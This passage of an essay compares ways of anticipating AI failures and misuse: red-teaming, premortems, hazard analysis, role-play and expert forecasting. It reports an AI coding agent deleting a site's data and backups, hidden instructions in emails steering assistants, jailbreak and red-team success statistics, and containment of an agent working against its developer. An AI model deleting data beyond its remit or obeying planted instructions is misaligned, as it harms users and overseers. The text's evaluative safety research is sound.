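The basic failure was also already public. In March 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that logs AI incidents, recorded *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*. According to the OECD's summary, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a website's data and backups during a server move.

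Playing an attacker would probably have revealed the failure in this case, even though nobody attacked. Someone playing a thief with a stolen laptop would look for tokens, find one that gave access to everything, and realise that he could permanently erase the database. Tokens with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion would stop the thief and limit the damage from a careless agent. But a company that thinks it has no enemies may not bother with the exercise, and imagining a thief gives it no reason to expect the same damage from a helpful assistant.

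### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had more warning than either of the others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists 13 times when its cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

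Waymo restricted freeway driving and rewrote the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reopened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix on 29 July.

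On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes another car trying to pass police cars the next day while they were deliberately holding back traffic. The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a fix and had taken its driverless cars off freeways everywhere.

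Waymo's recall report describes the June fix but not how Waymo tested it. In May the company said that its cars dealt with construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. But most of those zones were presumably on city streets, and the failures were clustered, with all 13 of the spring entries on three days (one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May). Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so thousands of safe trips past other closures are weak evidence that the cars will handle the next unusual one.

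By November this failure was known and no longer had to be imagined, but Waymo misjudged whether its fix would work. It may have made a similar mistake with school buses. In late 2025 it updated its software to stop cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that regulators are now examining came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

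### Premortems

A premortem needs no adversary. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it more than 30 years ago, and it usually goes like this:

1. The leader announces that the project has gone ahead and failed badly.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down why.
3. People take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has a new one.
4. The manager picks the most worrying reasons and changes the plan to deal with them.

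McDermott (2023), of the research organisation MITRE, says the exercise can take less than half an hour. She suggests describing a crystal ball that is always right and shows that the project has failed, but is too cheap to show why. The café owner might tell her staff that it is next April and she has switched off the AI assistant for good. Somebody will probably mention a double booking on Mother's Day. Somebody else may remember that customers email to ask which cakes contain nuts.

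In Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem*, the main purpose of a premortem is to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up. That would have suited the OpenAI testers who felt that something was off but had no measurement to support it. A premortem would have given them a reason to raise the concern, although someone would still have had to listen to it.

The article also cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The statistic has become popular, and other writers have turned it into a claim that premortems make forecasts 30% more accurate.

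The study supports neither version. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, and told some that the event had definitely happened and others only that it might. People who took the outcome as certain gave fuller explanations with more concrete incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. But *The premortem*, a critical guide to the technique, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't show whether certainty made them more accurate.

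Adding reasons can make a list worse. Suppose a team lists ten reasons a product might fail and four prove correct, a precision of 40%. If a premortem adds three reasons and all three are wrong, the list is 30% longer but covers no more of the actual failures, and its precision falls to 31%.

Later tests measured other things, such as confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague had 178 university students assess a plan for locking down during a swine flu epidemic, using one of five approaches. Confidence fell most among students who imagined that the plan had failed, about twice as much as among those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The effect is real and helpful to an overconfident team, but nobody carried out the plan to see how much confidence it deserved, and Klein was testing a method he had invented.

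*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame the imagined failure on bad luck, the weather or something else outside their control rather than on their own skill or effort. If an AI company's staff did this, they would list careless users and misleading road signs but omit the company's own decision to release the product. One suggestion that seems worth trying is that the leader could add a second round in which every reason must be something the team itself did.

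### Hazard analysis

Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have more systematic ways to look for accidents. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part could fail, along with the effects and possible causes of each failure. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

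Suppose the café's assistant reads a calendar that sometimes shows yesterday's bookings. The owner scores the resulting double bookings 4 for severity, 6 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 168. The assistant might also wrongly tell a customer with a nut allergy that a cake contains no nuts. She scores that 10, 2 and 8, which multiply to 160, so double bookings rank above an error that could kill a customer. Each score only ranks failures from lower to higher, but multiplying the scores treats them as measured amounts.

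Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from control instead of parts. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it because many accidents happen when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to avoid, such as an injured customer, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. It draws who or what controls what, including people and organisations, with the commands that go one way and the information that comes back.
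3. It takes each command, or control action, and asks how it could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. It works out why each of these might happen, often because the controller has a false picture of the situation.

For the command "confirm this booking", the second prompt in step three leads to the double booking. Step four then leads to a possible cause: the owner writes telephone bookings in a paper diary and copies them into the calendar at night. The assistant and the calendar both work correctly, so an analysis of broken parts could miss the problem.

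Like STRIDE, both methods use a fixed set of prompts to direct the search, but these prompts don't assume that anyone means harm. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to image generators in *Beyond the ML Model*, looking at how teams prepare data, combine models and use the product. They found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams. In a related study, they interviewed 30 practitioners, who thought the methods could usefully structure their risk assessments but would be hard to fit into the industry's pace.

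Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for containing an AI agent that might work against its developer. It identifies possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss. As in Rismani's work, an analyst produced a longer list, but neither study checked the list against later accidents.

Evidence from other industries gives reasons for caution. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system. The two methods found much the same kinds of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. Nada Atef Shebl and colleagues had two groups of hospital staff apply FMEA to the same process for giving antibiotics, and only 17% of the failures appeared on both lists. The results of the student teams using STRIDE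 also depended heavily on who was on the team.

### One closure, three methods

The Burlingame closure can illustrate how the methods differ. Because this example was written after the fact, it shows what kind of idea each method encourages but not which one works best.

A red team given an attacker's role might play a protester who dislikes driverless cars, like the activists in San Francisco who disabled such cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The protester would ask how to stop a car, and perhaps how to lure one into a closed lane by moving the cones. The second idea comes close to the actual failure, since it reveals that the car may misread cones. But the team could easily treat it as sabotage and recommend tamper-proof cones or better cameras, when in the actual failure the cones stood where the road crew had put them.

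Suppose Waymo holds a premortem in June, as it prepares to return to the freeways. A manager asks staff to imagine that it is November and California has banned the cars. Staff who had worked on the spring incidents would probably write "it happened again" within a minute. More useful answers would explain why it happened, such as that the fix suited the closures in the recall report but not others, or that a road crew started earlier than the published schedule. Some staff would also blame the crew for setting out its cones badly.

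*STPA.* An analyst might take "enter this lane" as the control action.

| Prompt | Unsafe result | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stops in a lane that is about to end | The software takes the open lane for a closed one |
| Given in the wrong situation | The car enters a closed lane | The software ranks another hazard above the cones |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car enters while the crew is still clearing up | The schedule lists the lane as open from 5 a.m. |
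| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps going after it has entered | It can't find a safe way out, and remote staff notice late |

Waymo itself gave the reason in the second row for the spring incidents, so the analysis did not find it unaided. Analyzing the company is more interesting, because STPA also treats it as a controller, with the control action "allow freeway driving". Waymo would give that command in the wrong situation if it sent the cars back before anyone knew whether the fix works on unfamiliar closures. The analyst would then ask what information Waymo gets before it decides, and whether it could learn of a weakness without another car entering another closure.

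Of the three, the attacker's role leads furthest from what happened. Waymo has written in its public safety reports that it uses hazard analysis, including failure mode analysis, and by June it had 13 real examples of the failure. It needed a good estimate of the chance that the cars would repeat it, which none of these methods produces, so better analysis may not have been what it lacked.

### Playing the machine

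A team can also have someone play the AI system, as in some tabletop exercises, where people work through an invented crisis. In games run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one participant plays the AI systems while others play governments and companies. The group held about 25 such exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025.

Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, has players run states and companies that compete to build advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) used facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years to describe patterns such as races between developers and fragile international agreements. They present these as things that happened in the games. Players who have read the same articles about AI races will probably race each other in the game, so the repetition is weak evidence that real governments would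 behave the same way.

Nobody seems to have scored either kind of game against later events. *AI 2027* usefully makes dated predictions, but it drew on trends and expert advice as well as exercises, so a correct prediction wouldn't show that the exercises had helped. The experiments on simulated interaction are somewhat encouraging because role-players did predict human decisions, but they provide no evidence about players whose character is software.

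A player who takes the role of the AI has a harder job than the students who acted as nurses and managers. Many people told to play the AI would imitate a film villain, but none of the three systems that failed was plotting anything. If told to play a helpful assistant, they may act with human caution. Abdelwahab notes that a person knows the difference between a company's live database and a test copy, and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent may do neither. An engineer playing the PocketOS agent would probably have refused to delete anything and so predicted the wrong outcome, which is the same mirror-imaging error that people made about the Soviet Union.

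Playing the people around the system looks more promising. For a freeway closure, one person could play the foreman, another a police officer, and a third the remote assistant watching several cars. The foreman might say that he never starts on time and moves the cones whenever the lorry arrives, which the engineers may not know. A second Waymo recall in November followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a car obeyed a police officer's directions, and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Someone playing that officer, with a few chairs for traffic, could have found the problem, though this too is easy to say afterwards.

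An AI system, unlike a terrorist or a foreign leader, is available for testing, so a team can check predictions about it. The team could give a player the agent's instructions, its permissions and only the information it would see, then ask the player to write down what they would do next at each step. The team could then run the real agent on the same task a hundred times in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage, and count how often it did what the player wrote. If the player predicts the agent's actions no better than a colleague who only read the system card, the team can drop the role and spend the time running the agent.

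## Do expert forecasts anticipate AI misuse better?

A company can test an AI agent repeatedly in a sandbox, but it can't test future fraudsters that way, so it can ask people who know about fraud, hacking or biology what to expect. Expert elicitation turns their answers into probabilities, rankings and dates, which somebody can check later. A role-play usually produces a plan with no indication of how likely it is. Even if seven out of ten groups choose the same attack in a role-play, that doesn't mean real attackers have a 70% chance of choosing it.

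### From five opinions to one number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert makes an estimate alone, discusses it with the other experts, and then makes a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates. For every quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Asking for more than a best guess helps to reduce overconfidence.

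Suppose the café owner asks five people how likely it is that a stranger will get her email assistant to obey a hidden instruction within a year. They answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, so the middle answer is 10%. They then discuss their answers, and the woman who said 60% explains that this has happened twice at the bakery where she works. When the five answer again, they say 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 50%, so the middle answer rises to 25%.

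If a stranger fools the assistant, the 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, while a 10% forecast would get 0.81 (lower is better). If nobody does, the scores are 0.06 and 0.01. One café can't show which forecast was better. But suppose 20 similar cafés had received the same forecast and strangers fooled five of their assistants. A forecast of 25% would then average 0.19, a forecast of 10% would average 0.21, and a forecast of 50% would average 0.25. These gaps are small, so it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

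Eliciting forecasts from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues ask, for example, how likely a crime group would be to succeed in developing a piece of malware if its AI could solve programming tasks up to a certain difficulty. Modeling a single kind of attack can involve tens of such estimates and take people who understand both AI and crime up to a month of part-time work. To test their checking process, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a wrong probability is easier than estimating it accurately.

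### The 2018 scenarios

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. They heard talks, then split into groups to discuss scenarios and defences. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented 19 scenarios based on the workshop and further research. This was looser than elicitation because the scenarios had no probabilities attached. The authors considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and didn't intend the scenarios as definitive forecasts.

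| Scenario in 2018 | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing, and chatbots that win victims' trust | Romance and investment scams that use AI personas | Right |
| Hacking tools that choose targets and avoid detection | AI agents carry out most of the work in some break-ins | Right |
| AI does criminals' routine work, such as talking to victims | Scam gangs use AI receptionists, translation and daily reports | Right |
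| Copying a company's model by sending it questions | Large campaigns to copy Gemini and Claude | Right |
| Fake videos of leaders | A fake video of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender, in March 2022 | Right, though people quickly spotted it |
| Automated state surveillance to suppress dissent | Chinese police in Xinjiang were already using such a system | Right, but not much of a prediction |
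| Propaganda tailored to individual voters | AI-written comments, articles and fake think tanks | Right about automation, less clear about tailoring |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Armies use cheap armed drones in huge numbers, many of them with human pilots | Right about drones, less clear about lone attackers |

Counting only the first six rows, at least 6 of the 19 scenarios closely match documented events, a precision of at least 32%. Checking the other scenarios thoroughly would probably raise that figure, but part of the increase would come from scenarios that were almost certain to come true, such as "increased scale of attacks".

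The specific entries are more impressive. Five years later, GPT-4's testers missed two of them, the copying of models and the use of AI for criminals' routine work. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and the fake law firms that OpenAI caught used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could have AI produce many versions of a malicious program and test them against security software, which is roughly what a Russian espionage group was doing by 2026.

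The forecasters reached many of these ideas without playing the adversary. They asked which parts of an attack depend on scarce human labour, and what would happen if software made that labour cheap. This question leads to dull jobs like translation as readily as to dramatic ones. OpenAI employees were among the authors, so the company already had a checklist that GPT-4's testers could have used.

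The timing was less accurate. The five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, but the first widely reported espionage campaign run largely by AI came to light in November 2025. Brundage and colleagues also cite a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast has a date but is hard to score, because the victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a machine wrote it.

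The scenarios also omitted sexual deepfakes, which were already online. The fake videos in the scenarios showed heads of state, perhaps because many people at the workshop worked on security and politics.

### University College London's ranking of crimes

University College London held a similar workshop in February 2019, with 31 people from universities, government, the police, defence and business. The organisers published the results in 2020. Small groups rated crimes by how much harm they would do, how much the criminal would gain, how achievable they were, and how hard they would be to stop. For each criterion, the groups placed the crimes on a grid with room for one at each extreme and four in the middle, so they couldn't give every crime a high rating.

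The organisers then gave each crime two totals, one for damage (harm plus gain) and one for feasibility (achievability plus difficulty of stopping), and used the lower one. A crime had to look both damaging and feasible to rank highly. For example, a crime that scored +3 for feasibility and −1 for damage ended up with −1.

Fake audio and video ranked highest, and that forecast has held up well. The participants imagined criminals impersonating people's children to get money from elderly parents, a fraud that has since become familiar through voice cloning. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

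The top group included five other crimes. Personalised phishing and AI-written fake news have happened, and so has something close to large-scale blackmail. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The other two crimes were disrupting AI-controlled systems and using driverless vehicles as weapons. Terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds in several Western cities in 2016 and 2017, which may have made the second idea seem more urgent. Waymo's failures at closed lanes were accidents, but the workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to call this a false alarm.

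The lower ranks contain clearer mistakes. The participants put AI-driven hacking in the middle group because they were unsure that criminals could carry it out. They put stalking and the abuse of partners near the bottom because they thought such crimes hurt one person at a time and can't operate at scale. Sexual deepfakes show the flaw in that reasoning, since each image may have only one victim but software can produce millions of images.

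The ranking also had no entry for AI-generated images of child abuse. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports that a study collected 3,512 such images from a dark web forum, and that 90% were realistic enough for the law to treat them like real ones. Burton (2025), in *AI and Serious Online Crime*, finds AI-enabled crime accelerating most clearly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The ranking included phishing and omitted child abuse material. It covered between one and three of Burton's four categories, depending on whether "impersonation" is read broadly enough to include financial crime, romance scams or both.

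### Forecasts about biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asks people for probabilities. Its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

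Most participants thought AI would not do that well until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. A second capability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived by then.

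The experts were wrong by at least five years, but their forecast was still useful because it was conditional. Anyone who saw o3's result could look up the risk the experts had forecast if such a model existed, which was five times as high. The experts also estimated how much remedies would help. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but this fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. Someone reading a red cell's plan might think of the same remedies, but could not learn from it how much risk they would remove.

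It will be very hard to find out whether the probabilities themselves are right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 94% chance of twenty years without such an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 74%. Both forecasts would get almost perfect Brier scores in every year without an epidemic, even though one is five times as high as the other.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices with and without language models provided a better test. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the novices in each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

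| Median forecast of novices who would succeed | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest from the truth, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to keep cells alive for the first time. But there were only 17 virologists and one trial, so their inaccuracy could partly be chance.

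Experts underestimated how well models would do on a written test, then overestimated how much models would help people at a laboratory bench. A general tendency to exaggerate or play down AI can't explain both errors, so the experts seem to have misjudged how a model's test performance relates to its usefulness in the lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices using language models can perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. Most novices with models still failed at the bench.

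Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but this may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and it doesn't mean the estimates became more accurate.

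### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers questions about AI every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by that year.

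Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Probabilities let them compare accidents and attacks on the same scale.

One of the panel's forecasts should be checkable in 2027. In 2025, people reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. Simply extending the growth rate since 2022, without considering AI, gives about $27 billion for 2026 and more than $80 billion for 2031. If the experts' forecasts aren't more accurate than that, their knowledge of AI isn't adding much.

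The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but the difference would hardly matter to a company that wanted to know whether governments were about to intervene.

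### Would role-players have done better?

None of these studies had role-players answer the same questions as the experts, so they can't show which method is more accurate. The experiments on conflicts come closest to a direct comparison, and role-players easily beat experts who used no method. But those experts didn't discuss and revise their estimates as they would in IDEA, and they were predicting what a few known people would decide. Total losses from cybercrime would be harder to role-play because they depend on millions of people.

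The laboratory trial suggests a fair way to test whether playing the role improves forecasts. If researchers repeat the trial with newer models, they could ask one group to forecast the result in the usual way. A second group, with no more experience, would make its forecast after a day in a laboratory playing the novice and trying to grow cells with a chatbot's help. A virologist who watched the second group might also revise the 40% estimate. Participants would play an ordinary beginner, but the same design would work for an attacker whenever there is a safe task to measure.

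### Letting role-players propose and forecasters weigh

The two methods could also work together. Role-players are good at producing a detailed sequence of steps, and forecasters can estimate the probability of each one. Suppose a red cell proposes that Callum, the sacked barista, hides an instruction in an email to cancel the café's milk. Forecasters give a 20% chance that he tries, a 50% chance that the assistant obeys, and a 60% chance that the dairy acts on the message. Multiplying these gives the path a 6% chance of success. Suppose they also give a 10% chance to a second path, in which a fraudster writes to thousands of businesses. The probability that at least one path succeeds is then 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%.

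Murray and colleagues combine steps and paths in much this way. The arithmetic treats the two paths as independent, which is often wrong. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so success at different steps tends to be correlated.

A more basic objection is that forecasters can't weigh a path that nobody has proposed. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term, a probability for everything they left out. If the café owner sets it at 5%, her total rises from 15% to about 20%. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge leaving out some paths. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk.

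People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, the share that people gave to "all other problems" rose only from about 8% to 14%, when it should have risen to nearly half.

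Red cells could help here in two ways. To forecast cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, then kept mostly those that were plausible and had happened before. They accept that this favours familiar attacks, but think it reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. A red cell could try to make some discarded combinations work. An organisation could also have two red cells list attack paths separately, then compare the lists. If most paths appear on both, there may be few left to find, but if hardly any do, the leak term should be large.

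### When a good story raises the odds

Role-play may also make the forecasters' job harder, because a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a test of this on professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The first group's average answer was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break.

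One story in Brundage and colleagues' report has the same appeal. In it, a cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park at night, follows two identical robots into the lift, spends the next day collecting litter, and then recognises the finance minister and explodes. A good red cell will produce many stories like this, in which each detail makes the attack easier to picture but the exact story less likely.

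Some of the detail is useful, though. A forecaster who learns from a role-play that assistants obey hidden text in emails has good reason to raise her estimate for all attacks of that kind, as well as for the one on Callum. Organisers can check whether forecasters do this by asking for the probability of any successful attack through email before and after revealing the red cell's paths. They could also give half the forecasters the full story and the other half a single sentence with the same technical facts. If the first group gives a higher probability, the difference probably comes from the storytelling, and the organisers should use the second group's answers.

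## How do instructions, players and scope shape what is found?

The wording of a red team's instructions can change what it finds. Suppose the café owner asks two friends to test her email assistant. She asks one to see what goes wrong and the other to try to get a customer's home address. The first may notice the double bookings, but the second has no reason to look at the calendar.

### Forty-five ways to ask for trouble

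Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise required and the time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The instructions for one exercise were to "make the AI behave badly", while others included a full classification of harms. Instructions for AI attackers usually began by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teamer, whereas those for people usually began with an objective and often listed things they must not do.

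The researchers then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets (5 × 3 × 3). For physical harm, the goal was simply "physical harm" in the broadest version, loss of life in the middle one, and step-by-step directions for making a particular poison in the narrowest. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

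The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success of attacks nearly as much as the choice of model. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. Starting from the average success rate of roughly 17%, increases of that size would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. If a company finds few psychological harms, its model may be safe, or it may have asked its testers to look for other harms.

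| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% medium, 17.3% narrow |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition marks a boundary that may trigger a refusal. But the rows for examples and definitions compare only the five original briefs, which also differed in other ways. The results on the kind and detail of harm are firmer because the researchers varied these deliberately. The main patterns also held when they used a stronger model as the attacker or the target.

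The experiment used only AI models as attackers and did not test role-play, so it is only indirect evidence about human teams. A person who gets bored with testing questions about poisons may try another subject and find a problem nobody asked them to look for. Twenty near-copies of one attack also count as twenty successes, so worked examples could raise the success rate while narrowing the range of harms a team finds.

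### What people found under different briefs

A comparison of exercises with human testers points to the same conclusion. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with details such as which rule to break, how aggressively to try, and which group of people to target. The researchers then sorted a sample of these conversations by topic, along with samples from a red-teaming exercise by Anthropic, a public one at the DEF CON hacker conference, and real conversations in which users had reported that a chatbot misbehaved.

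| Topic (share of conversations) | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

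STAR's testers talked so much about bias because they were following instructions to do so. None of the three exercises covered advice much, although it was the most common topic in users' reports. This gap is stronger evidence about failure paths than about misuse, though, since scammers who get what they want from a chatbot have no reason to report it.

Comparing success rates between exercises is harder still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many such comparisons are meaningless because the exercises pursue different goals or count successes differently. Suppose an attack works on a given model on one try in twenty. An exercise that scores each try separately will report a success rate of 5%. An exercise that allows ten tries and counts the attack as successful if any of them works will report about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

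### Who plays

Security enthusiasts are good at breaking a defence that somebody has pointed out to them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of an online platform with 30 challenges in attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people working by hand were sometimes about five times as fast on puzzles that needed a creative idea. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been the most skilled, which could explain part of the difference in success rates. It would be sensible for people to think of the attack and software to try its variations. But the organisers had already chosen the targets, so the results don't show whether these players would choose the same targets as a criminal.

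Subject specialists know what people in their field will ask an AI system to do. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who wrote 376 prompts. Medically trained reviewers checked the 1,504 responses from four versions of ChatGPT and found 20% inappropriate, about half of them because of factual errors. In one case, the model wrote a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, after a user posing as a doctor asked for one to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace. A reviewer also noticed that when the model invented home lives for patients, it gave a white patient a supportive husband and two children but described a black patient as divorced and living alone.

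The prompts were mostly ones a busy doctor might type, so participants didn't need to play an adversary to find these failures. Clinicians worked alongside engineers and students, so we can't tell from the 20% figure how much the clinicians' knowledge contributed.

Specialists also matter when judging how harmful an answer is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that ratings of equally dangerous content differed by 100 points when only the surface wording changed. It also warns that people without technical knowledge may be unable to tell how harmful an answer about a nuclear reactor or a computer exploit is. They could easily report a useless recipe because it sounds frightening, or overlook a working one because it sounds dull.

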